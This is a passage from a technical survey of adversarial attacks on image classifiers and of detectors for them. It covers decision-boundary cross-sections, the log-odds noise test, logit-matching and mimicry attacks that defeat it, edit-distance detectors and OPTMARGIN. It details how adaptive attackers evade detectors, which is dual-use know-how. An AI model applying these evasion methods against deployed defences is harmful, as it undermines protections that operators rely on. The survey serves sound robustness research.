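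If w is one of the axes, the same plot shows a straight boundary 1.62 from the centre. If one axis is 60 degrees from w and the other is perpendicular to w, the boundary appears at 3.24. A cross-section can therefore make the boundary look farther away than it is but, apart from errors due to a coarse grid, not closer.

An adversarial direction runs from the original image to an altered one that an attack has found. In the linear example, it matches the gradient direction for every attack in the first section's table. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the image changes, so the gradient at the original image may not point to the closest boundary. The adversarial direction always crosses a boundary, but which one depends on the attack. A blank plot is therefore hard to interpret unless its caption gives the directions and how the researcher chose them.

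### Fifty directions to a nearby boundary

A plane has two dimensions, and the image can move in 3,072. To find out how many directions lead to a nearby boundary, Paiton and colleagues search for them one at a time. For each new direction they look for the change δ that minimises

1 / L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the cross-entropy loss for the correct class and κ is a weight that a binary search sets. The altered image must have a wrong label and valid pixel values, and δ must be perpendicular to every direction already found. The first result approximates the shortest way to the boundary, and later ones are usually longer. The search is greedy, so its distances are upper bounds.

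They ran the search on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and stopped it after 50 directions per image. It found all 50 for every image.

With a linear classifier, the search in the two-class example would end after one direction, because the first direction is w and moving perpendicular to w does not change the score. With ten classes, it would end after at most nine, ignoring the effect of the pixel limits, because there are only nine independent differences between logits. The search can find fifty directions in a deep network only because the network's decision boundaries bend.

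The following counts come from the accuracies that Paiton and colleagues report for two ResNet-50 networks. Each count is the number of images, out of 100, whose label changes within a given L2 distance along the first or tenth direction.

| L2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
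|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, nearly all the labels change within a distance of 0.25, and the tenth direction is almost as useful to an attacker as the first. In the adversarially trained network, a similar number change only at a distance of 2. In both, the distance grows more and more slowly as the search adds directions, and most of the growth comes in the first few. The changes become noticeable at about the twentieth direction in the adversarially trained network, but only beyond the fiftieth in the ordinary one.

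To test the space between the directions, Paiton and colleagues also mixed them at random, 100 times for each set, and searched along each mixture for the boundary. It was usually close there too, though for some images it was much farther away. These averages exclude every mixture that reached the boundary only outside the valid pixel range (up to 60% of mixtures for the ordinary network), which probably removes more long distances than short ones. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already black or white, and for more than 95% of images the search found fewer than 30 directions.

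Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial images are isolated points or lie in thin spikes of the wrong class. They also mean that if a detector blocks movement in one direction, an attacker on an ordinary network can use dozens of others that work nearly as well.

The boundary's shape also depends on training. Curvature at a point is 1/r, where r is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there, so a straight line has a curvature of 0. A boundary in many dimensions has a separate curvature for each of many perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues computed these curvatures for 50 images from second derivatives of the difference between two logits. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both close to the images and farther away. Training changed the boundary's distance and curvature much more than architecture did. Curvature was also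 much lower in random subspaces than in the subspaces the search had found, so a random plane tends to show neither the boundary nor its bends.

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the variety of wrong classes among the 50 directions. For eight of the ten image classes, the wrong labels were spread more evenly in the adversarially trained ResNet-50. This complicates a rule of thumb from the *EasyRobust* toolkit, where Mao and colleagues write that a robust model should show fewer colours around an image, with the correct class covering the largest area. Both can be true because a class map has a fixed width. When the boundary moves outwards, the other colours fall outside the map, whereas Paiton and colleagues' search follows each direction until it meets another class. The number of colours therefore depends on the width of the plot, and two networks are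 comparable only if their plots have the same scale.

### From the adversarial cone to the log-odds test

All the cross-sections so far are centred on a benign image. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, also looked at the surroundings of adversarial images. The vertical axis of their plot is the attack's change to the image, and the horizontal axis is a random perpendicular direction. The colour shows the probability of the correct class, averaged over many random directions. The original image is a third of the way down the plot and the adversarial image two thirds. Around the adversarial image, the probability of the correct class is low inside what they call the adversarial cone and higher on both sides of it.

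A defender cannot draw this picture for an incoming image, because it requires the unaltered original and the correct label. But the cone suggests a test that needs neither. If the correct class surrounds an adversarial image, a small random change to the image should shift its logits towards that class. A benign image's logits should not shift towards any particular class.

Let y be the predicted class and z any other class. The log-odds are the difference between their logits, Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y, which is negative because y has the highest logit. The test adds random noise η to the image many times and averages the change in the log-odds:

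g(x) = average over η of [ (Z(x+η)_z − Z(x+η)_y) − (Z(x)_z − Z(x)_y) ]

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others, so the test normalizes this change separately for each pair, subtracting the mean for benign images and dividing by the standard deviation. It flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class z, and it estimates the correct label as the class whose result exceeds its threshold by the most.

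Suppose the classifier calls an image a deer, with a logit of 8 for deer and 3 for truck. Under noise, the average logits are 6 and 5. The log-odds of truck against deer rise from −5 to −1, so g is 4. If benign "deer" images show an average change of 0.5 towards "truck" with a standard deviation of 1, the standardised value is 3.5. With a threshold of 2, the test flags the image and suggests that it shows a truck. Noise alone would not have corrected the label, since deer still has the higher logit. Roth and colleagues also found that noise raised the probability of the correct class on their network but did not make it the highest.

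Roth and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks against PGD at 8/255 and detected 93.8% to 99.1% of the adversarial images, with false alarm rates of 0.2% to 1.4%. On five networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they detected 99.6% to 99.9% at 2/255, with false alarm rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. The detector also caught 91.6% of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack on one CIFAR-10 network, but with a false alarm rate of 4.8%. A separate measurement showed that a difference in distance to the boundary did not explain these results.

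Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the noise. This attack runs PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the image keeps its wrong label when noise is added. The detection rate fell to between 71.4% and 81.3% on the three CIFAR-10 networks, at false alarm rates of 2.8% to 4.5%. They considered these detection rates remarkably high. They did not report the same test on ImageNet.

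### How attackers removed the cone

Tramèr and colleagues explained why the attack with noisy copies had done so poorly. They split the statistic into two parts:

g(x) = average of [ Z(x+η)_z − Z(x+η)_y ] + [ Z(x)_y − Z(x)_z ]

The first part is large if noise often changes the label, and the second is large if the classifier is very confident without noise. In the deer example, the two parts are −1 and 5. PGD moves images deep into the wrong class, which makes the second part abnormally large. Carlini-Wagner images have a large first part because they lie so close to the boundary that a little noise changes the label. Averaging PGD over noise reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged. To pass the test, an adversarial image needs to match an ordinary benign image in both classifier confidence and resistance to noise.

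Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector with feature matching, altering each image so that its logits matched those of a benign image from another class. The altered images always fooled the classifier. The detector flagged 17% of them, and a version of the detector that uses ten kinds of noise flagged 10%. When the attack also averaged the matching objective over noise, the detector flagged none.

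Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently developed nearly the same attack. Their logit mimicry attack copies the average logits of all benign images in the target class, rather than the logits of one benign image. It has one target for the image without noise and another for its noisy copies, and gives the second target three quarters of the weight. In the deer example, the attack might aim for logits of 4 and 1 without noise and 3.75 and 1.25 with it, which makes g equal to the benign average of 0.5.

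The table lists the detection rates by dataset. The results from Hosseini and colleagues are for the noise strength at which mimicry did worst.

| Dataset and network | Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five networks (Roth and colleagues) | PGD | 99.6–99.9% | 0.3–1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (Roth and colleagues) | PGD | 99.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (Roth and colleagues) | PGD averaged over noise | 71.4% | 4.5% |
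| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (Tramèr and colleagues) | Logit matching | 17% or 10% | default thresholds |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet (Tramèr and colleagues) | Logit matching averaged over noise | 0% | default thresholds |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (Hosseini and colleagues) | PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (Hosseini and colleagues) | The same, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 5% |
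| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (Hosseini and colleagues) | Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 5% |

With mimicry, the detector flagged adversarial images less than half as often as benign ones, probably because the attack aims at the average of a class and most benign images differ from that average. Neither reply tested the ImageNet networks. The detection rates for those networks therefore come only from attacks that did not try to evade the detector, and the CIFAR-10 results give little reason to expect the rates to hold up against attacks that do.

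Hosseini and colleagues also redrew the plot that had inspired the detector. The cone appeared around images from the Carlini-Wagner attack, as Roth and colleagues had found, but not around images from the mimicry attack, which were almost as robust to noise as benign ones. So the cone was a property of the attacks that researchers had used to make the plot. An attacker who knew about it could produce adversarial images without it, on the same network and within the same budget of 8/255.

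To test whether a different detector could find other differences in the logits, Hosseini and colleagues trained a small neural network to separate benign from adversarial images, using the logits with and without noise. After training on mimicry images, it detected 62.7% of them at a false alarm rate of 5%. When they added the new detector's loss to the attack, the detection rate fell to 1.7%. They then alternated between attack and training for 25 rounds. The resulting detector caught 83.1% of the original mimicry images but only 2.9% of images from a new attack on it.

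They conclude that the statistics of logits cannot be used to detect adversarial images, but an experiment on one network and one dataset is not enough to establish that. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching the logits of another class is hard on an adversarially trained network, so their attack would probably fail there. They leave open how well the log-odds test would do on such a network.

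### What a jagged or flat plot can mean

Researchers also use cross-sections to judge whether an attack fairly tested a classifier. Gradient masking can make a weak classifier look robust, and a plot of the loss sometimes shows the masking.

The clearest case is the defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke. They changed an image by at most 0.1% along a random direction and plotted the correct class's lead over the next-best class. Even at this scale, the curve had plateaus with sudden jumps between them. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial images by chance.

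The plot also suggested a remedy, because averaging over a larger area may show the overall slope of a surface that is jagged at a small scale. At each step, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% when the defence was combined with adversarial training.

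A flat loss plot is harder to interpret. Multiplying the weights w and the constant b of the linear classifier by 1,000 raises the score of the benign image from 0.9 to 900. The labels don't change, and the boundary is still 1.62 away. But the probability of the wrong class is now about e⁻⁹⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. The loss and its gradient are therefore both zero, and FGSM does not change the image. A plot of cross-entropy would be flat on the correct side of the boundary, but the decision surface would still slope towards the boundary, and an attack that uses the logits directly would succeed as easily as before.

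A robust network can produce a flat plot too. In the cross-sections of *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, the decision surface of an adversarially trained MNIST network stays flat for changes of up to about 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in its training. The paper also warns that a network can do well against PGD and still be easy to fool with other attacks, and gives the example of defensive distillation, which trains a network on the output probabilities of another.

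A smooth plot also does not rule out gradient masking, as recent work on fast adversarial training illustrates. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each image needs many gradient steps, so faster versions use a single FGSM step. These versions are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy against PGD falls to nearly 0%, often within one pass through the training data, while accuracy against FGSM rises, sometimes above the accuracy on benign images.

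*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) plotted the loss around an image as this happened. Early in training, the loss surface was close to a plane, and the network did about equally well against FGSM and PGD. A few updates before the collapse, the decision boundary began to wrap around both the original image and its FGSM version, leaving a dip between them. The dip then grew into a region of wrong labels. FGSM always jumps the same distance and lands on the far side of this region, where the label is right, but PGD takes smaller steps and lands inside it.

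Their measurements show that testing a single step size can be misleading. For a network trained at 8/255, accuracy against FGSM dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was high at 6/255. An attacker with a budget of 6/255 can still change the image by only 2/255, so a larger budget can never make a network safer. If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack is missing some adversarial images within that budget.

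Teymourian and colleagues note that the surface close to the original image is "not purely jagged" and has a regular curvature. A plot would look harmless if it covered only this area, left out the FGSM direction, or used a grid so coarse that it skipped the region of wrong labels. Averaging over many random directions, as in the plots of the adversarial cone, can also smooth away narrow features.

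Teymourian and colleagues try to catch the problem earlier by measuring the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step. Where the loss is linear, the two gradients point the same way and the cosine is close to 1. In one training run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The measure adds almost no computation because training already computes both gradients. It covers only the direction of the FGSM step, so it can miss curvature in other directions.

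A more direct check is to run an attack that needs no gradients. Tramèr and colleagues write that even attacks using only the classifier's final label can do as well as gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving. The paper on the defence with the jagged surface left out these attacks and relied instead on images made for a separately trained copy of the network, which often fail to fool the original.

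## The distance from an input to a change of label

A cross-section shows the decision boundary only where the plotted plane cuts it. Edit distance instead gives one number per image, which measures how far the image must change before its label does. A detector can compare this number with a threshold, but researchers disagree about which images are suspicious. Some detectors flag images whose labels are too easy to change, and others flag those whose labels are too hard to change.

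### Estimating the distance

The most direct way to measure the distance to a change of label is to run a minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, on the incoming image and record how far the attack moves it. This works for both benign and adversarial images because the attack succeeds on any change from the current label.

Another method searches along a chosen direction. Suppose the label is different at a distance of 4, and the boundary lies at 1.62, as in the linear example. Binary search first checks the midpoint, 2, where the label is new, and keeps the interval from 0 to 2. It then checks 1, where the label is old, and keeps the interval from 1 to 2. After ten checks the interval is about 0.004 wide. If the label changes several times along the line, binary search may settle on a crossing beyond the first. Checking evenly spaced points outward from the input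 usually avoids this, but it can miss a region narrower than the spacing.

A detector can also count the steps an attack takes before the label changes. If each step moves every pixel value by at most α and the label changes after K steps, the boundary is at most K·α away in L-infinity distance. The path may bend, so the real distance can be much shorter. Counts are comparable only between runs of the same attack with the same step size.

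Each of these methods gives only an upper bound on the distance, because a closer image with a different label may lie in a direction that the search didn't try. Trying only widely spaced distances can loosen the bound further. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) estimates how far an image is from a change in its true class, measured in the latent variables that generate the image. It runs PGD at nine budgets, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8, and takes the smallest that works, so even a perfect attack could overstate the distance by almost a factor of two.

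Formal verification can prove a lower bound on this distance, but Zhao, Chen and colleagues note in *Attack as Defense* (2021) that it does not scale to large networks. They therefore used the CLEVER score, a statistical estimate of the smallest change that could alter an image's label, based on the extreme values of gradients sampled around the image. Computing the score for one CIFAR-10 image took them about 1,150 seconds on a single graphics card.

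### Near the boundary or far from it

Zhao and colleagues argue that adversarial images lie closer to the boundary than benign ones. Training moves benign images away from the boundary, while attackers want small changes and so tend to stop just across it. *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?* (2020) makes a similar case for attacks that minimise L2 distance, and uses the fact that a classifier's output is usually more sensitive to small changes near a boundary.

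To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues computed CLEVER scores for the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and for adversarial versions of them. A lower score means a smaller change should alter the label. Their attacks included the basic iterative method (BIM) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). Like PGD, BIM repeats small FGSM steps, but it starts from the image itself rather than a random point nearby. JSMA changes a few pixels at a time.

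| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3.56 | 0.385 |
| FGSM | 0.109 | 0.274 |
| BIM | 0.026 | 0.033 |
| JSMA | 0.055 | 0.013 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |

Roth and colleagues found the opposite, with benign images slightly closer to the boundary than adversarial ones. They used DeepFool, followed by a binary search to locate the boundary precisely, and measured a mean L2 distance of 0.27 for benign images and 0.37 for adversarial ones.

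The two results are consistent because the attacks stop at different points. By default, Roth and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps with a budget of 8/255, and PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. On the straight line from the original to the altered image, the wrong class overtook the right one 43% of the way along, on average, so the attack went more than twice as far as it needed to. The software that Zhao and colleagues used can run BIM for a fixed number of steps, but they chose the version that stops once the label is wrong, so their BIM images lie just across the boundary.

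Their FGSM results fit this explanation. FGSM takes one large step and doesn't stop at the boundary, and on CIFAR-10 its images scored 0.274, compared with 0.385 for benign images, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two papers used different networks and different estimates of distance, so their absolute numbers aren't comparable. But the attack largely determines whether an adversarial image is near the boundary.

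An attacker can also choose the edit distance. For an image with the average values that Roth and colleagues measured, the distance on the line from the original to the PGD image is zero at the boundary and 0.37 at the end. It changes continuously as long as the label stays the same, so the attacker can stop at a point in between where it equals the benign average of 0.27.

No attacker can make an adversarial image farther from a change of label than the size of the alteration that produced it, because the original image has a different label. A detector that measured these distances exactly could therefore catch every attack with a budget of 8/255 by flagging every image within 8/255 of another label.

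Such a rule would raise many false alarms. On the most accurate CIFAR-10 network of Roth and colleagues, PGD at 8/255 reduced accuracy from 96.2% to 2.6%, so the rule would flag at least 97% of the benign images that the network labels correctly. On an adversarially trained network of the same design, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 55.2%, so the rule would flag at least 37%. To lower these rates, a detector needs a threshold below the attacker's budget, but it can then miss adversarial images that lie beyond the threshold.

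### Attacking an image to test it

The detector in *Attack as Defense* runs an attack on each incoming image and counts the steps until the label changes, because CLEVER scores take too long to compute. FGSM always takes one step, so it is useless for this. Zhao and colleagues chose four other attacks: JSMA, two forms of BIM and an attack that uses only the classifier's final label.

One version of the detector needs only benign images to set its threshold. For each of the four attacks, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the step counts for 1,000 benign images. A new image's count is suspicious if it is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, which is true of about 10% of benign images. For example, if benign images take 60 steps on average with a standard deviation of 20, a count of 30 is 1.5 standard deviations below the mean and therefore suspicious. The combined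 detector flags an image if its count is suspicious for at least two of the four attacks.

The table shows the share of images that the combined detector flagged.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.1% | 70.8% | 97.2% |
| JSMA | 99.8% | 98.2% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 95.7% | 78.9% | 96.4% |
| Benign | 5.2% | 9.8% | 11.8% |

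The low rate for FGSM on CIFAR-10 is expected from the CLEVER scores. The 78.9% for Carlini-Wagner is harder to explain, because these images should be the closest to the boundary.

The step counts can also be very coarse. On ImageNet, BIM took an average of one step to change the label of an adversarial image and four steps to change that of a benign image, and the threshold was set at two. This single test caught 95.2% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of benign ones. An attacker could evade it by making the label last for two or three more steps.

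Zhao and colleagues considered two ways for an attacker to do this. The first is to raise κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, which pushes the image deeper into the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the number of steps needed to change the label again from 1.4 to 34.4. It also made the attacker's change to the image about 2.4 times as large, with its L2 size rising from 0.41 to 0.99.

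They then tested the detector on MNIST with κ between 0 and 20. It caught every image up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. They also added an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, and flagged images that differed too much from their reconstructions. This second detector missed 21% of the images at κ = 0 and none at κ = 20, so the two together caught every image.

This test is weaker than it looks because it stopped at the value of κ where the first detector had begun to fail, and the attack made no attempt to fool the autoencoder. The attack also stayed well below the stated limit of 8.4 in L2 distance. In the example shown, it changed the image by only 3.87 at a κ of 20.

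On CIFAR-10, they combined the detector with an adversarially trained network and limited changes to an L2 norm of 1.6. Without the detector, the attack succeeded on 72% of images with κ at 0, on 21% with κ at 10, and on none with κ at 15 or more, because it could not find an image within the limit. With the detector, it succeeded on at most 3% at any κ tested. The paper's introduction and conclusion report a drop from 72% to 0%, but that is for a κ of 0, where the attack does nothing to evade the detector. The 3% figure is more relevant, although it comes from one kind of attack.

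The second way is to include the detector's step count in the attack's objective. Zhao and colleagues call this infeasible, because the count has no gradient and computing it would mean running a complete attack inside every step, but they didn't test it. An attacker doesn't need the exact count. Two years earlier, in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) had approximated a similar count from the classifier's output after a single step. They used the approximation as a term that makes labels easier to change. Reversing the term's sign should make labels harder to change, which is what an attacker on this detector needs.

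### Distances in a thousand directions

Edit distance measures only the shortest way to the boundary. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance in many random directions and recorded which class lay on the other side. They wanted to improve on region classification, a defence that gives an image the most common label among random points in a small cube around it. Region classification works well against images just across the boundary, because most points around them still have the right label.

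To show its weakness, they designed an attack called OPTMARGIN. It looks for a small change that gives the wrong label to the image and to 19 copies of it, each shifted by a fixed distance in a different random direction. The objective is

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ₂₀)

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one and c a weight. Each ℓ is the lead of the correct class over the next-best class at one of the 20 points, and it counts as zero once the correct class has lost its lead. The shifts stay the same throughout the search. Because they are perpendicular to one another, a random point near the image is likely to have the wrong label too.

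On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, OPTMARGIN changed pixel values by a root mean square of 1.13 brightness levels, compared with 0.82 for Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0. Region classification gave the correct label to 71% of the Carlini-Wagner images but only 5% of the OPTMARGIN images, so a change about a third larger was enough to defeat the defence.

He and colleagues then searched at larger distances. For each CIFAR-10 image, they followed 1,000 random perpendicular directions and checked the label every two brightness levels, an L2 distance of about 0.43. They plotted the distances at which the label changed in ascending order and coloured each point by the neighbouring class. Because the directions were random, whereas Paiton and colleagues searched for ones that reach the boundary quickly, the plot shows how far an image can move in a typical direction before its label changes.

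For Carlini-Wagner images, the curve was almost flat and close to zero, and the neighbouring class was usually the original one. The OPTMARGIN curves were higher, but below those of benign images. On MNIST, no simple threshold on either the smallest or the median distance separated OPTMARGIN images from benign ones.

A second measure, purity, is the share of directions that lead to the k most common neighbouring classes. If 900 of 1,000 directions lead to "deer", 60 to "horse" and 40 to "dog", purity is 0.90 for k = 1, 0.96 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 3. Carlini-Wagner images had especially high purity, because one class nearly surrounded them. Purity alone was much less useful against OPTMARGIN and FGSM.

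He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the sorted distances and the first three purity values. The table gives the network's error rates when it was trained on images made with one attack and tested on images made with each of the two attacks.

| Classifier under attack | Attack used to train the detector | False alarms | Missed Carlini-Wagner | Missed OPTMARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
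| MNIST, ordinary | Carlini-Wagner | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, ordinary | OPTMARGIN | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | Carlini-Wagner | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OPTMARGIN | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | Carlini-Wagner | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | OPTMARGIN | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
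| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OPTMARGIN | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The paper's main result, an accuracy of 90.4%, comes from the second row. It counts only the worse of the two kinds of error, here the 9.6% of benign images that the detector flagged. By the same measure, the best CIFAR-10 result is 96.4%, but the CIFAR-10 detectors were trained on only 350 examples and tested on 100.

A detector trained only on Carlini-Wagner images missed between 40% and 74% of the OPTMARGIN images, because it had learned to recognise images next to the boundary and OPTMARGIN images lie farther from it. Training on OPTMARGIN images worked much better, but that requires knowing the attack in advance.

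Even detectors trained on FGSM images had difficulty detecting them. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, such a detector missed 32.9% of FGSM images and raised false alarms on 20.0% of benign ones. In a small ImageNet experiment, it missed 41% and raised false alarms on 39%, little better than guessing. FGSM changes an image more than the other attacks do and leaves it farther from the boundary, so the image's surroundings look more like those of a benign image.

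He and colleagues left open whether an attacker could imitate the whole profile of distances and neighbours. They designed OPTMARGIN to beat region classification, not to imitate the profile. Collecting a profile is slow, taking about 70 seconds per image in their slowest experiment.

### Stable under noise but close to the boundary

Yu, Hu and colleagues expected benign images to be close to the decision boundary and treated a large distance from it as a sign of an adversarial image. They relied on theoretical results showing that, in high-dimensional spaces, natural images probably lie near the decision boundary of any classifier. Yet random noise seldom changes their labels. The linear example has both properties, since its boundary is 1.62 away in the direction where it is closest and about 90 away in a typical random direction.

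Their detector tests for both.

- The noise test adds random noise to the image and flags it if the class probabilities change too much.
- The step test runs PGD on the image and flags it if the label takes too many steps to change, either to a randomly chosen class or to any other class.

An image just across the boundary passes the step test but fails the noise test. An attacker can pass the noise test by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class, but the step test may then flag it. Yu, Hu and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 1,000 ImageNet images. As an attack made the images more stable under noise, the number of steps needed to change their labels grew. After 400 steps of the attack, the middle ranges of these step counts for benign and adversarial images barely overlapped.

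This detector and the one in *Attack as Defense* both count attack steps, but one flags images whose label flips after very few steps, while the other treats them as normal. The rule that flags them was designed for adversarial images just across the boundary, and the other rule for images pushed far beyond it, so each can work against the attacks that inspired it.

Yu, Hu and colleagues tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector and used an objective with four terms. The first term rewards a wrong label, and the second rewards stability under noise. The other two reward a label that changes after a single step, either towards a random class or away from the current one. The attacker could change images by up to 0.1 in L-infinity distance, about 25/255, which often leaves visible traces. At a false alarm rate of 20%, the detector caught at least 49% of the adversarial images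 on ImageNet and 37.4% on CIFAR-10. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the lowest detection rate on ImageNet fell to 26.4%.

The table gives the detection rates for the ImageNet attack with the PGD loss at three learning rates, which set the attack's step size. Each row has a false alarm rate of 20%.

| Test | Learning rate 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 58.5% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| Steps to a random class | 20.5% | 64.9% | 72.4% |
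| All tests combined | 49.4% | 49.0% | 61.2% |

With small steps, the attack did well on the step test and poorly on the noise test, and with large steps the results were reversed. Yu, Hu and colleagues took this as evidence that the two conditions exclude each other for adversarial images. But an attack whose terms were poorly balanced would produce the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, changing only the learning rate lowered the combined detection rate from 99.8% to 66.0%, which suggests that the attack was far from optimal.

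Tramèr and colleagues later attacked this two-criterion detector as one of thirteen defences and showed that both conditions can hold at once. Their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% with a detection rate of 0%, and accuracy on ImageNet to below 1%. Yu, Hu and colleagues had advised against using the detector on data such as CIFAR-10, where images are less stable under noise and farther from the boundary. The ImageNet result therefore matters more, since the detector's assumptions were supposed to hold there.

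### Plotting loss against edit distance

A scatter plot can combine edit distance with the classifier's confidence by showing each image as a point, with edit distance on the horizontal axis and loss on the vertical axis. A detector has no access to the correct label of an incoming image, so it has to compute the loss against the predicted label. With ten classes, this loss ranges from 0, when the predicted label has probability 1, to 2.30, when all ten classes have equal probability.

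A plot of the loss for the correct label would look far more impressive, but drawing it requires already knowing the correct labels. Every adversarial image would have a high loss simply because the classifier mislabels it, and so would every benign image that the classifier gets wrong.

The numbers below are invented to show where each kind of image would fall. The rule accepts an image if its edit distance is between 0.10 and 0.40 and its loss is between 0.01 and 0.50.

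| Invented input | Probability of predicted label | Loss for predicted label | Edit distance (L2) | Position in the plot | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, clear photograph | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | centre | accept |
| Benign, ordinary photograph | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | centre | accept |
| Benign, ambiguous photograph | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.04 | upper left | flag |
| Minimally altered, first | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.002 | upper left | flag |
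| Minimally altered, second | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.01 | upper left | flag |
| High-confidence, first | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.45 | lower right | flag |
| High-confidence, second | 0.99999 | 0.00001 | 0.60 | lower right | flag |
| Adaptive, first | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.25 | centre | accept |
| Adaptive, second | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.22 | centre | accept |

Without the last two rows, the plot shows a clean separation, and the rule catches all four adversarial images with one false alarm. With only a lower limit on distance, the rule would miss the high-confidence images, and with only an upper limit, it would miss the minimally altered ones. The adaptive images lie among the benign ones, so no other threshold on these two axes would separate them without also flagging benign images.

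The ambiguous photograph is next to the images an attacker has minimally altered because both kinds of image have two nearly tied classes and a boundary close by. If a classifier often receives benign images that are hard for it to classify, there will be many false alarms in this corner.

The second axis may also add less information than it seems to. In the two-class linear example, the score is 0.554 times the distance to the boundary, and the loss for the predicted label depends only on the size of the score. At a distance of 1.62, the loss is 0.34 for both benign and adversarial images. All points therefore lie on a single falling curve, and either axis determines the other. In a deep network, the logits change at different rates around different images, so points can leave the curve, and only these departures give the plot an advantage over a single score.

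An attacker has to control both coordinates, the loss and the edit distance. Matching the logits of a benign image sets the loss but not the edit distance, which also depends on how the classifier behaves near the image. The attacker can include a term for the edit distance in the attack's objective, as Yu, Hu and colleagues did, or move the image along the line to its original until the distance looks normal.

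Zhao and colleagues published a related scatter plot of CLEVER score against JSMA attack time for 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used it to check that images with lower scores are quicker to attack, which justified replacing the score with a step count. Both axes measure how hard the label is to change, so the plot doesn't test whether confidence adds information.

### Levenshtein distance between lists of neurons

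The Levenshtein distance can be applied to images indirectly, through a network's responses to them. One way is to rank the network's neurons by how strongly each responds to a small change in the image, then compare that ranking with a typical ranking for the predicted class. If the typical order is A, B, C, D, E and a new image gives A, C, B, D, E, the distance is 2, because two substitutions turn one list into the other.

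This number does not measure how far the image is from another label. It also does not reflect how much the neurons differ in sensitivity, so swapping two neurons with almost equal sensitivity can add as much to the distance as swapping two that differ greatly. The comparison becomes a detector only with a threshold and measured rates of detection and false alarms. An adaptive test would have to replace the ranking with a smooth approximation, since the order of a list has no useful gradient.

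## Projections of images and internal features as detectors

Unlike edit distance, which describes each image on its own, a projection places many images on one map, where a detector can flag an image that lands away from the benign ones.

### Principal components of pixels

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction in which a collection of images varies most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all earlier components. An image's coordinate on a component is the dot product of that component with the difference between the image and the average image. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so PCA gives 784 components. A two-dimensional PCA plot shows the first two coordinates, but an early detector relied on the last ones.

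Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that adversarial images have unusually large coordinates on the late principal components, where benign images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST by averaging the size of each coordinate separately over benign images and images from their own attack. The averages matched on the early components but differed clearly on the late ones. The detector successfully detected images from attackers who did not know about it.

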